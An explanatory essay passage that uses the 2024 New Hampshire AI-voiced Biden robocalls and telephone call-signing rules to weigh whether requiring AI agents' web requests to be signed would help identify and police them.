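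A valid signature does not guarantee that a call is honest. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The calls displayed the number of a former state party official who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls on the network, had signed them with an A-level attestation. It later agreed to pay $1 million to settle the FCC's case.

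In this case, compulsory signing didn't stop the calls, and the A rating made them look more trustworthy than they were. But a signature names the company that vouched for a call, so a regulator has someone to question and penalise. For agents, the nearest equivalent would be a platform that signs requests for all its customers. A duty to sign would help a shop find the platform, but how much the shop could learn about the customer from the signature would depend on how carefully the platform had checked that customer.

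Signatures also get lost on the way because older telephone equipment can't carry them, so a call may arrive unsigned even though the first company signed it. The receiving phone company therefore can't treat a missing signature as proof of fraud, much like a shop that receives an unsigned web request.

Phone companies have to register with the FCC, which can order other companies to stop accepting calls from one that breaks the rules. The web has no equivalent means of enforcement, because nobody has to register before sending a request and a person can run an agent from a laptop with a downloaded model. A government could probably require OpenAI, Meta and a few large platforms to sign their agents' requests. Extending that requirement to everyone would mean either licensing the software people use to browse the web or letting sites refuse any visitor who can't prove that no agent is involved.
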